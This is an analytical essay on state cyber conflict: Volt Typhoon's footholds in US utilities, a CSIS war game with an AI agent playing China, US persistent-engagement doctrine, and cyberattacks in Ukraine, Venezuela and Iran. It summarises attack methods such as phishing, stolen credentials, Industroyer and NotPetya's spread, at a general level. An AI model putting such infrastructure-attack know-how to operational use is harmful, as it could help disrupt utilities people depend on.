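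CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a war game in which CSIS tried out the idea with members of two House committees on 21 July 2026. The lawmakers played the US government. An AI agent called Red Kraken, trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played Beijing. In the scenario, set in the summer of 2027, Chinese forces had effectively quarantined Taiwan. Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten targets, from ports and railways to AI software for planning shipments. To win a target, a side needed three more tokens there than its opponent.

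The lawmakers spread their defences widely. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept running. When the lawmakers moved to protect the main transport hubs, Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers with the military. In the last move it attacked undefended AI systems, trying to corrupt the data that planners use to forecast demand and assign cargo. CSIS concluded that China would measure success by the time it gained, and that the damage would not need to be permanent.

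The game can illustrate where defences might be thin, but it is weak evidence of what China can do. The three-to-five-day figure came from the game's rules and assumptions. The rules also let an attacker succeed by spending enough tokens, whereas real hackers would first need years to gain access and might lose it. Red Kraken also appears to have chosen its targets after the lawmakers had placed their defences, so the lawmakers, with ten targets to protect, were almost bound to lose somewhere.

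### Frightening the public

To cause panic, China would have to interrupt services that people notice, and do so in many places at once. Small utilities like Littleton's would be useful for this because the targets would not need to be militarily important. Haugh told CBS News that trouble inside the United States would also draw attention and resources away from the Pacific.

The hackers might be able to disrupt services without reaching operational technology. In May 2021 criminals locked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down its pipeline as a precaution, and for several days drivers queued for petrol and emptied filling stations across the south-east. China could attempt something similar at several companies at once by wiping their office computers, which would take far less preparation than Stuxnet did.

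But utilities use different equipment, so hackers who wanted to do more than wipe office computers would have to prepare separately for many of them. The effects of an attack can also be brief. In July 2026 hackers interfered with a pump at a water treatment plant in Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,800 people. Noyes (2026), in *America's Water Systems Are Under Attack. We Are Not Ready*, reports that the crew isolated the system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in around 90 minutes. If China attacked hundreds of towns at once, there would be too few specialists to help with repairs, so recovery would probably take longer.

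The greater risk for Beijing is that an attack could unite Americans at the start of the conflict. People who lost their water supply might well demand a war that many of them had wanted to avoid.

### Making Washington hesitate

Mike Rounds, the Republican senator who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, thinks China mainly wants to deter the United States. He told CBS News that Beijing could threaten to disrupt American financial markets if Washington intervened in a conflict. Such a threat would require the least from China, because it might work without an attack.

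However, a threat can only deter if the other side knows about it, and China officially denies responsibility. In 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published several reports that blamed Volt Typhoon's activity on a criminal ransomware group. The center also accused US intelligence agencies of inventing the Chinese link to win bigger budgets from Congress. The evidence in AA24-038A makes this hard to believe, since the hackers kept their access for years and ransomware groups do not usually wait that long to demand payment.

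In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported on a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. American officials raised the intrusions, and Wang Lei, a senior Chinese foreign ministry official, responded with remarks that connected them to US support for Taiwan. He did not say outright that China was responsible, but most of the Americans present took his words as an indirect admission and a warning. The account comes from the American side, and the remarks were vague enough for Beijing to deny that reading. The vagueness may have been deliberate, since it would let China threaten the United States without admitting to the intrusions.

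The American advisories have had a similar effect, because the public and Congress learned from them about the Chinese footholds while Beijing kept denying them. Gartzke and Lindsay pointed out that a state cannot boast of secret access without losing it, and the advisories partly solve that problem for China. Even if China loses the footholds that investigators find, Washington may still worry about the ones they missed.

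Washington might not react cautiously, though. If American investigators found fresh intrusions in port and railway systems during a standoff over Taiwan, they could take them as the start of an attack, as Buchanan and Cunningham feared. The president might then send forces sooner, or order cyber attacks on the Chinese units responsible. He might also decide the threat was a bluff. The proposals to agree on red lines around critical infrastructure are partly meant to reduce this risk.

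### Whether the footholds would work

Sceptics point out that no state has yet caused large, lasting disruption to a society through hacking alone. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine took long preparation, but power returned within about six hours. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer studied Russian operations against Ukraine and concluded that attackers have to trade speed, intensity and control against one another. A stronger effect, for example, usually requires longer preparation and carries a greater risk of discovery or unintended consequences.

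By this argument, Volt Typhoon has spent years on options that might gain China a few days. Those days could matter a great deal if China planned to seize Taiwan before help arrived, but much less if it planned a months-long blockade. Past cases are an uncertain guide because nobody has tried to disrupt dozens or hundreds of utilities at once, after years of preparation, during a war between great powers. The hackers may have found that they can't do this reliably, or they may have had no reason to reveal the ability.

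China appears to be practising attacks on foreign infrastructure. In early 2026 Recorded Future News, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported on leaked technical documents about Expedition Cloud, a training platform where Chinese operators could rehearse attacks on copies of neighbouring countries' networks, including power and transport systems. The documents referred to opponents around the South China Sea and Indochina. One group of trainees would study a network, and another would use the results to attack it. Stuxnet's developers reportedly practised on real centrifuges, whereas a platform that can copy many networks would let China prepare for many targets at much lower cost.

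The leak is stronger evidence of intent and method than of success. A copy of a target's systems is only as accurate as the intelligence used to build it, which may be one reason Volt Typhoon collects diagrams of control systems. The documents, as reported, concern China's neighbours and do not establish that anyone has rehearsed an attack on American utilities.

### The diagnosis in "The Cyber Gap"

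In September 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, published *The Cyber Gap*, a report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi that treats Volt Typhoon as part of a wider shift in power. They argue that China can now threaten the systems the United States needs "to fight, govern, and function", and find that the United States has neither adequate defences nor a credible way to deter such attacks.

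They put much of the blame on the United States itself, where technology companies sell insecure products, utilities have put off modernising their networks for years, and government policy keeps changing. The American response has done little to alter China's behaviour. *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China*, a shorter Council on Foreign Relations article by Adam Segal, lists recent court-approved operations: the US government disabled a network of infected devices in 2024, removed malware from more than 4,000 computers in 2025, and in August 2026 seized platforms that Chinese hackers had used against NASA and the Federal Reserve. The longer report concludes that American operations have interrupted individual campaigns without seriously reducing China's capacity, and Silent Train is a good example of this.

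The paper proposes making technology companies share what they know about Chinese campaigns and penalising them for selling insecure products. Infrastructure companies would have to meet minimum security standards. The government would carry out more operations against Chinese hackers, threaten sanctions and export controls, and rebuild its own cybersecurity agencies. Haugh likewise warned after his dismissal that American capacity was shrinking while China's grew. According to the paper, these measures would probably not keep China out, but they could raise its costs and stop one break-in from spreading to thousands of other organisations.

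The evidence that American defences are weak is strong, and Littleton's failure to install a repair is typical of it. The claim that China has pulled ahead overall is harder to judge, because Washington keeps its access to Chinese networks secret. Beijing may be just as worried about intrusions it has not found. The report also describes China as "pre-positioning malware", but AA24-038A found that Volt Typhoon mostly relies on stolen passwords. The difference matters to defenders because software that scans for malicious files will miss an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

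Gabbard told the Senate in March 2026 that US intelligence agencies expect the intrusions to continue. The agencies also judge that Chinese leaders have no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed date for taking the island. If they are right, the footholds are a long-term option, and China will have to keep renewing them for years as American utilities repair their firewalls and change their passwords.

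AI could change how long such footholds last. Ferren and colleagues warn that AI models can now find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders repair them, but say the same models can help secure software on a large scale. They estimate that the United States leads China in AI by only a few months. If they are right, Volt Typhoon gives both governments a reason to want better models, since China wants to keep its access and the United States wants to remove it. So far this is mainly an argument by American experts about what Washington should do. The public record on Volt Typhoon does not show that either government has sped up AI development because of it.

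## American operations inside rivals' networks

The United States also breaks into its rivals' networks, and since 2018 it has done so under a published doctrine. US Cyber Command calls the doctrine persistent engagement because its hackers contest rivals continuously instead of waiting for attacks and threatening to punish them. The Department of Defense (2018) described one part of the doctrine, "defend forward", as disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source, even when that activity falls short of armed conflict. General Paul Nakasone, who took over Cyber Command that year, told a dinner audience that it meant "getting into our adversary's networks", because the adversary never rests (Pomerleau, 2018).

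In its 2018 strategy, the Pentagon also directed its hackers to collect intelligence and prepare capabilities for use in a crisis or war. American planners had already done this in Iran for Nitro Zeus. The same strategy endorsed a United Nations norm against damaging other countries' civilian infrastructure in peacetime. Hidden access to a power grid is consistent with that norm only if it does not count as damage.

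### The theory of agreed competition

Much of the doctrine came from academics. In The Cipher Brief's *Triggering the New Forever War, in Cyberspace*, Jason Healey traced it to articles that Richard Harknett, Emily Goldman and Michael Fischerkeller published in 2016 and 2017. They argued that deterrence was of little use against rivals who never stopped hacking. Cyber Command adopted their ideas in a "vision" document in March 2018. The document listed two risks, the strain on scarce personnel and accusations of militarising cyberspace, but did not discuss escalation. Two months later, Fischerkeller and Harknett tried to address escalation in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* (2018).

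They start from the premise that networks connect everyone, so a rival can reach a ministry or a factory at any hour and states are in "constant contact". Software also changes all the time, so neither an intruder's access nor a defender's security lasts long. A state therefore has to keep looking for openings in other states' systems while closing its own.

They also argue that small operations add up. One theft rarely changes the balance of power, but a long campaign might. They point to China's theft of data on the F-35 fighter and to North Korea's bank thefts, which they think helped pay for its nuclear weapons. A government that responds only to attacks serious enough to justify war could lose ground for years without ever responding.

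Rivals have reasons to stay below the level of an armed attack. A destructive cyber war would probably be long and expensive and would win little that lasted. It would also give the victim the right, under the UN Charter's self-defence article, to respond with bombs and missiles. Fischerkeller and Harknett infer that America's rivals had already set a ceiling by their own behaviour. They call the result "agreed competition", adapting a term from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, who observed that two sides in a limited war may respect limits they never negotiated and do not fully understand.

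Under this theory, a state that breaks into more systems, or works through more third countries, is still only competing. It may intensify the contest by making its operations more frequent, longer or more visible. A state escalates when it causes physical damage. The more the rivals compete, the better each learns which operations the other will tolerate. The danger comes from a lasting imbalance, because a state that keeps losing ground may see no way to recover except a destructive attack. Fischerkeller and Harknett therefore conclude that American inaction would be more dangerous than action.

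The theory's claim about learning is its weakest part, because rivals can learn limits only from operations they notice and interpret correctly, and most operations are secret. The theory is also hard to reconcile with the goal in the title of Cyber Command's vision document, to "achieve and maintain cyberspace superiority". Lasting American superiority would put rivals in the position that Fischerkeller and Harknett consider dangerous. The two acknowledge that a state with a sustained advantage has reason to hold back.

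Their evidence that physical damage need not start a spiral of escalation is also thin. They cite a 2008 explosion on an oil pipeline in Turkey, damage to a German steel mill in 2014, and Stuxnet. Later reporting cast serious doubt on whether hackers caused the pipeline explosion, and no government has publicly identified the steel mill's attackers. Iran probably did retaliate for Stuxnet.

Another difficulty is that the ceiling depends on effects. Hidden access to a power grid has no effect until someone uses it, so two rivals could fill each other's grids with malicious code and still be competing within the rules, though a government that found the code might disagree. A few months later, Fischerkeller conceded in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* (2018) that the competition was still maturing and that states could disagree about which operations were acceptable. In Lawfare,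 James Miller, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Neal Pollard welcomed the idea of bargaining through actions but doubted that rivals could confine an agreed competition to cyberspace. A government that is losing in cyberspace can respond with sanctions, arms sales or troops.

### The Internet Research Agency, 2018

The first known use of the doctrine was against the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans online to inflame political disputes before the 2016 presidential election. Cyber Command attacked it during the November 2018 congressional elections, using powers that President Trump and Congress had granted that year. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump confirms cyberattack on Russian trolls to deter them during 2018 midterms* (2020), the attack began on election day and lasted several days. American officials said the attack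 stopped the Russians from running a campaign to cast doubt on the results.

The evidence for the operation is strong because both sides have confirmed it. When a columnist asked Trump in July 2020 whether he had authorised it, he answered "Correct". The Federal News Agency, a Russian outlet with links to the company, had described an attack on its own servers more than a year earlier, though it gave the date as 5 November, the day before the vote. Meduza's *News agency tied to Russia's ‘troll factory’ says it was targeted* (2019) reports the outlet's claim that the Americans got in through an infected iPhone that an employee had connected to his computer. By the outlet's account, they disabled two of the four hard drives in an office server and erased data on servers it rented in Sweden and Estonia. The outlet stayed online and called the attack a "complete failure". According to Global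 Voices, BBC Russian's sources inside the troll factory described more serious damage, saying the attackers had wiped the servers of the department that dealt with the United States.

It is much less clear whether the operation protected the election. In *What to Make of Cyber Command's Operation Against the Internet Research Agency*, Buchanan (2019) offered three explanations for the quiet vote. Russia may have planned to use only this company, in which case Cyber Command stopped it. Russia may have planned a wider campaign that the Americans also stopped, partly through operations that remain secret. Or Russia may have decided to do little in 2018 and wait for the presidential election. Buchanan thought the public evidence could not settle the question. He also noted that conditions were favourable, because the company was easier to hack than a Russian intelligence service and Cyber Command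 needed to disrupt it for only a couple of days. So short a disruption would matter less to Volt Typhoon's operators, who can wait years before they need their access.

### American code in Russia's power grid

On 15 June 2019 Sanger and Perlroth (2019) reported in the New York Times that the United States was placing computer code inside Russia's electricity grid and other targets. Current and former officials told them the intrusions were a warning to President Vladimir Putin and a secret companion to the operation against the trolls. The newspaper called the code "potentially crippling malware" (quoted in Lin, 2019). The officials said American hackers had put reconnaissance probes into the grid since at least 2012 (WSVN, 2019), so the preparation for sabotage was new. A classified presidential document of 2018 let Nakasone carry out offensive operations without asking the president each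 time.

The evidence for the report is moderate. The reporters spent three months interviewing officials, but nobody has published the code or named a company where Russian engineers found it. Trump called the story untrue. The Moscow Times' *Russia Thwarts U.S. Cyber Attacks on Its Infrastructure* (2019) says an unnamed Russian security source told state news agencies that Russia had noticed such attempts and neutralised them. This is weak corroboration, because Russian officials had reason to present themselves as victims and competent defenders. Officials at the US National Security Council told the newspaper they had no national security concerns about publication. This is more telling, because they are unlikely to have said so if the story could have cost the United States valuable access.

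If the officials wanted Russia to read the story, it was an attempt at deterrence. A leak lets a government threaten a rival without revealing which systems it has entered, and the American advisories about Volt Typhoon may have done the same for China. CERT-EU's *US & Russia mutually targeting their power grids* (2019), a memo from the European Union's cyber response team, suggested that publication was probably part of the plan. The Internet Governance Project asked whether the intrusions were part of persistent engagement or preparation for war. The second description fits better, because code in a power grid doesn't stop trolls or spies and is useful only when someone activates it or threatens to.

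### The National Time Service Center

On 19 October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security publicly accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps China's official time and distributes it to telephone networks, banks, power companies and the armed forces. According to Fortune (2025), the ministry alleged that in 2022 the NSA exploited flaws in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to steal information from the phones of the centre's staff. The NSA then allegedly used 42 hacking tools against several of the centre's internal networks. MLex's *China accuses US NSA of cyberattacks against Beijing's timekeeping hub* (2025) dates those attacks to between 2022 and 2024.

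The target would make sense for a saboteur, because telephone networks and power grids need precisely synchronised clocks, and small errors can make equipment fail or shut down. According to *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025), published in the state-owned China Daily, the ministry warned of possible blackouts, financial disruption, paralysed transport and even failed space launches. It did not report that any of these had occurred. An ordinary spy would also be interested in the phones of people who run a timing system.

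This is the least certain of the three cases. *China finds "irrefutable evidence" of US NSA cyberattacks on time Authority* (Paganini, 2025) repeats the ministry's description of its proof, which no independent investigator has publicly confirmed. The ministry is a rival intelligence service, and it made the accusation after two years of American complaints about Chinese hackers. The allegation is still plausible, because breaking into foreign networks is the NSA's job and the Pentagon has said openly that it prepares for war this way.

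These three cases are probably a small part of the total. The Department of Defense's *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary* reports "a significant number" of defend-forward operations since 2018 but gives no figure.

### Fear, imitation and escalation

Critics of the doctrine expected it to make rivals more afraid and more aggressive, as Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma predicts. After the grid story, CERT-EU judged it "highly likely" that others would build up their own ability to attack electricity grids and step up their intrusions. An essay in Lawfare warned that the pattern of the previous three decades might not last another decade, and that cyber conflict could become less stable as other crises multiplied.

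The best evidence on escalation comes from records of past incidents. For *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness searched public sources for cyber operations between rival states from 2001 to 2011. They found 110 incidents, which they grouped into 45 disputes. Only 20 of the 126 pairs of rivals had used cyber operations against each other, and most incidents did little harm. Fischerkeller and Harknett cite Valeriano and Maness's later book on the same decade as support for their own theory.

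*Cyber Strategy* (2018), by Valeriano, Maness and Benjamin Jensen, extended the work and covers 192 operations from 2000 to 2014. The target made a political concession after only 11 of these, about 6 per cent, and the attacker had usually applied other kinds of pressure too. States that retaliated in cyberspace mostly did so at a similar or lower level of severity. Armed retaliation was almost unknown. The nearest examples come from wars already under way. An American drone killed an Islamic State hacker in Syria in 2015, and in May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using.

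These figures support the idea of a ceiling, but they do not show that persistent engagement created or maintains it. Nearly all the restraint they record came before 2018, when American commanders still needed much more permission to attack. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), Valeriano and Jensen argued from the data that restraint had worked and that the new American posture put it at risk. The data also leave out operations that nobody discovered or published, and the researchers often had to infer who was responsible and how operations were related.

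Survey experiments help to explain the restraint. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to hypothetical attacks. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyber attack than after a conventional attack that did the same damage. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television news reports of attacks on infrastructure. Cyber attacks did produce strong support for retaliation, but only when they killed people. The attackers in those reports were terrorists, and public opinion is only one influence on a government, but the result suggests that the record of mild incidents is a poor guide to what would follow a lethal attack on a water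 system.

War games come closer to how officials decide. Schneider studied six that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016. In five of them, players launched cyber attacks only after conventional fighting had begun, because they worried that earlier attacks would escalate the crisis. But they generally did not retaliate when the other side launched cyber attacks on them. A crisis could therefore be safer than its participants expect, though the players were mostly American, and Chinese or Russian commanders might react differently. Booth and Reddie's larger wargame, in which threats could stop planned cyber operations, also suggests that a cyber dispute need not get out of control.

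A government may choose a cyber operation to avoid escalation. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off an air strike, and Cyber Command attacked Iranian military computers instead. This approach works only as long as both sides consider the cyber operation milder than a military strike.

It is harder to tell from the evidence whether rivals imitated the United States. States have built up their cyber forces, and Jason Blessing, in *The Global Spread of Cyber Forces, 2000–2018* (2021), counted 61 countries with military cyber units by 2018. But most of that growth came before persistent engagement. According to the US government, Russia had put malware in American power plants and pipelines before the New York Times reported in 2019 on American operations in Russia's grid, and advocates of the new doctrine cited that malware to justify it. Volt Typhoon was also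 inside some American networks before the report. These dates rule out the simple explanation that Beijing copied what Washington did to Russia in 2019. American intrusions may still have encouraged China to continue, and China could have known about earlier ones from Snowden's documents or its own investigators.

The record therefore gives little support to the fear that peacetime intrusions will escalate to armed conflict. It fits a slower build-up, in which each government cites the other's intrusions to justify more of its own. Neither the incident data nor the experiments cover the case that worries Buchanan most, in which two nuclear powers find each other's code in their networks during a military crisis.

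### The strategy of March 2026

Trump's second administration wants more offensive cyber operations. *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), which the White House published on 6 March, has six "pillars", the first of which commits the government to use all its offensive and defensive cyber capabilities and to defeat adversaries before they get into American networks. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026), the administration will also create new incentives for private firms to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. The strategy leaves open how far a company could go, which matters because a foreign government might treat a company's attack as an attack by the US government.

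The other five pillars cover lighter regulation, federal networks, critical infrastructure, new technologies and the workforce. All six resemble earlier American policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026). The strategy mostly changes the emphasis, and it leaves budgets and details to later policies.

The administration promises to adopt AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction, to expand "network defense and disruption". It also promises to protect the data centres and models on which American leadership in AI depends. These promises are direct evidence that Washington sees better AI partly as a means of winning in cyberspace. They do not show that cyber competition is the main reason for American AI development, which private companies lead and fund largely on commercial grounds.

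Ferren, who co-wrote the Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, criticized the thinking behind the Trump administration's strategy shortly before it appeared. In *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat*, he accepts that American cyber operations have worked against Islamic State propaganda, Russian election interference and ransomware gangs, but argues that they cannot work against China.

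His first reason is that American hackers have fewer ways into Chinese networks, because China filters traffic at its borders, imposes security rules on network operators and increasingly uses its own technology. Each operation also needs its own intelligence and tools, so it is hard to carry out many more. His second reason is that China recovers quickly. Its hackers draw on a large supply of contractors, universities and technology firms, and if the Americans take down one group's servers, the work moves to another provider, much as Volt Typhoon moved to Silent Train.

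Ferren also doubts that the threat of retaliation would deter China. China steals technology to become self-sufficient and gains footholds in networks to prepare for a possible war, and he considers both aims too important for it to give up. The United States tried to set limits on commercial theft in 2015 and later on footholds in civilian infrastructure, but China violated both. Only sanctions, export controls or restrictions on market access might hurt China enough to deter it, and American leaders have been reluctant to use them over hacking.

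Ferren adds that constant peacetime operations take skilled people away from preparing for war, when cyber attacks are most useful because they can be combined with conventional forces. The administration has cut the budget and staff of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, and is rolling back security rules for infrastructure companies. He would put the effort into defence, including hardening military networks, so that Chinese planners could not count on paralysing an American response over Taiwan.

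The administration's strategy addresses some of these concerns. It says that the United States will not confine its responses to cyberspace and will use "all instruments of national power", which Ferren says deterrence requires. It also includes plans to harden infrastructure and federal networks, so it is less one-sided than he expected. It cites the part American capabilities played in the operations against Iran's nuclear sites and the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro as proof that they work. But those were military operations against much weaker states, so they provide little evidence of whether the United States can stop a campaign by China.

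Defenders of persistent engagement can draw a better reply from the theory itself. Cyber Command expected hostile hacking to continue, but hoped to make most of it inconsequential by forcing rivals to spend more on defence and by disrupting the most dangerous operations before they did harm. On this view, China's continued activity does not prove that the doctrine has failed, because it might be worse without American pressure. Ferren cannot disprove that from public information, but the doctrine's defenders have not published figures that would support it, such as how long disrupted groups stay out of action or how many hackers China has moved to defence.

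His objection to relying on offence is easier to check. Six months after the strategy came out, *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Segal and Ferren, 2026) reported that hackers linked to Iran had attacked industrial controllers at American water utilities, and that at least 12 states had reported incidents in July alone. Operators in several states reportedly lost control of equipment, and water pressure fell. Iran is much weaker than China and had already seen what American forces could do, but this did not protect utilities whose controllers had flaws that hackers could reach.

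## Cyber operations in wartime: Ukraine, Venezuela and Iran

States that gain access to a rival's networks in advance expect it to help them in a war. Russia has tried to use such access against Ukraine, which it has fought since 2014 and invaded on a far larger scale in February 2022. The United States combined cyber operations with military force twice in early 2026, first in a raid on Venezuela and then in a war with Iran.

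### The Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies for one to six hours. They had entered the companies' office networks months earlier through phishing emails, then collected the passwords they needed to reach the control systems. On the day of the attack, they took over the operators' computers and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations while staff watched their cursors move. They also wiped computers, disabled the devices that passed commands to the substations, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage. Engineers restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

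The same group, a GRU unit that security companies call Sandworm, attacked a transmission substation north of Kyiv on 17 December 2016. The city lost about a fifth of its electricity for a little over an hour. This time a program called Industroyer sent the commands to the breakers, so the hackers didn't have to open them one at a time. Dragos, an industrial security firm, concluded in 2019 that the hackers had also tried to disable the relays that protect equipment from dangerous currents, so that engineers would wreck the equipment when they restored power. That part of the attack failed because of a mistake in the code.

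Neither blackout won Russia any territory or concessions. The hackers gained practice, but so did Ukraine's engineers, who learned to keep manual controls in working order. Explosives had also proved more effective at cutting power. In November 2015 saboteurs blew up the pylons that carried electricity to Crimea, which Russia had seized the year before. Well over a million people lost power, many of them for days.

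### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 Sandworm released NotPetya, a destructive program made to look like criminal ransomware. The hackers had broken into the small company behind M.E.Doc, tax software that many Ukrainian businesses used, and they distributed NotPetya through its updates. On each infected machine the program looked for passwords in memory and used them to log in to other computers. It also spread through a Windows flaw using EternalBlue, a hacking tool stolen from the NSA and published. Microsoft had issued a fix three months earlier, but many companies had not installed it. NotPetya then scrambled the computer's disk and demanded a ransom, although paying could not bring the data back.

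NotPetya could infect a foreign company through a single office in Ukraine. It crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and a European subsidiary of FedEx, and it also reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The White House later roughly estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion, and no other cyber attack is known to have cost as much. Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. It could do so partly because a power cut in Ghana had taken one server offline before NotPetya reached it, and that server held the only surviving copy of the company's log-in data.

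NotPetya disabled computers at Ukrainian banks, ministries and shops for days, but the front line did not move. The attack also angered governments that had no part in the war, and the United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia for it in February 2018. Nobody outside Russia knows whether the planners expected the program to spread so far or lost control of it, but most of the damage fell on companies whose losses put little pressure on Kyiv. NotPetya is still the best evidence that a cyber attack can do economic harm on the scale of a natural disaster.

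### Viasat and the 2022 invasion

About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe. The modems belonged to customers of KA-SAT, an internet service run by the American company Viasat and used by Ukraine's armed forces and police, among others. The hackers got in through a badly configured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that managed the modems, and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory. The satellite kept working, but Viasat had to ship tens of thousands of replacement modems. A German manufacturer also lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, which continued to generate power.

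This was Russia's best-timed cyber operation, because it struck Ukraine's military communications just as the army most needed them. Its value is less clear. Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, at first called it a huge loss of communications, but later said the army had relied mainly on landlines and kept the satellite service as a backup. Ukraine also began receiving Starlink satellite terminals within days. The attack may have added to the confusion of the first hours, but it did not stop Ukrainian commanders from organising the defence of Kyiv.

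Ukraine had also prepared for other attacks. A week before the invasion, its parliament allowed the government to move its data to computers abroad, so the records could survive even if a server in Kyiv was wiped. A team from US Cyber Command had spent part of the winter searching Ukrainian networks for intruders. In April 2022, Ukrainian defenders and the Slovak security company ESET found a new version of the Industroyer malware inside an electricity company and prevented a blackout that, according to officials, could have affected two million people.

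Russia's hackers also ran short of tools. Their attacks became much less sophisticated within weeks as they used up what they had prepared, according to research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment cited in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar decline, with Russia's hackers mostly collecting intelligence for missile and drone strikes and supporting its information campaigns after the opening attacks.

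On 10 October 2022 Sandworm opened breakers at a Ukrainian substation, the same day Russia began a mass missile attack on the country's cities and power system. Louise Marie Hurel treats this as a coordinated operation in *Layered Ambiguity*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. The security firm Mandiant, which investigated the intrusion, noted the timing but did not have enough evidence to establish a link. Missiles and drones did far more harm to the grid that winter and left millions of people without power. In December 2023 hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and many of its 24 million subscribers lost service for days. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been inside Kyivstar's systems since at least May, but that the army had suffered little because it did not depend on the civilian network.

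### The raid on Caracas

On 3 January 2026 American forces flew into Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in an operation called Absolute Resolve. Parts of the city lost power during the raid. Trump told reporters the lights had gone out because of "a certain expertise" the United States had. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had begun "layering different effects" as the aircraft approached. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (April 2026), the head of Cyber Command praised his staff for combining "cyber effects and intelligence" with the mission. These statements establish that Cyber Command took part, but none of the three men said outright that hackers had cut the power.

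That claim comes from anonymous officials and from experts who examined the pattern of the blackout. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) lists the signs: only areas near the operation went dark, the lights went out at once without flickering, and several substations were working again within two hours. Gary Barlet, a former US Air Force cyber officer, said that bombed substations would not have recovered so quickly.

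Physical damage, however, could explain the power cuts without any hacking, according to experts who studied videos and photographs of the substations. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes images of at least three damaged substations, with large bullet holes, wrecked equipment and leaking oil. Patrick Miller, who runs a company that secures power systems, asked why anyone who was going to shoot up a substation would also need a cyber attack. Some of these experts also thought that cuts of a couple of hours were consistent with physical damage, the opposite of Barlet's reading. The length of the cuts does not establish whether hacking caused them, since the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, which was caused by hacking, lasted up to six hours.

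The Americans had other ways to cause a blackout. Hurel mentions graphite bombs, which short-circuit power lines by scattering conductive fibres over them. These could also cause a sudden, local outage that engineers could fix fairly quickly. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that spies or Venezuelan accomplices might have flipped switches by hand. Venezuela's grid was so decayed that any of these methods might have worked.

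Jamming could also explain why Venezuela's air defences failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects ‘at the Forefront’* reports that the 150 aircraft in the raid included Growlers, navy aircraft that jam radar and communications. CSIS's *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe* adds that the defenders had left their anti-aircraft systems in the open without camouflage, which made them easy to bomb.

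Prepared access may have been most useful before the raid. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, estimated that planners needed months to find cyber targets but only days to choose bombing targets. Hackers who watched the grid during those months could have learned which substations mattered most and told the pilots where to aim. Hurel is almost certain that the United States had access to Venezuelan networks for intelligence, but she doubts that a cyber attack decided the outcome. The raid depended on disabling the air defences and getting troops to Maduro, and the Americans could do both without a blackout.

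### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Two days later, Caine told reporters that Cyber Command and Space Command had been the "first movers" in the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury. He claimed they had disrupted Iran's communications and sensors and left it unable to "see, coordinate, or respond effectively", according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, called his remarks the most public acknowledgement so far of Cyber Command's role.

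Caine did not name a network that hackers had disabled. More than 100 aircraft took off in the first wave, and American forces hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with command centres among the priorities. Bombing or jamming could therefore also explain any loss of communications or radar. Iran's internet outage is hard to interpret too because, according to MP-IDSA's *Cyber Operations in the Israel–US Conflict with Iran*, the Iranian government had itself imposed a blackout to prevent unrest.

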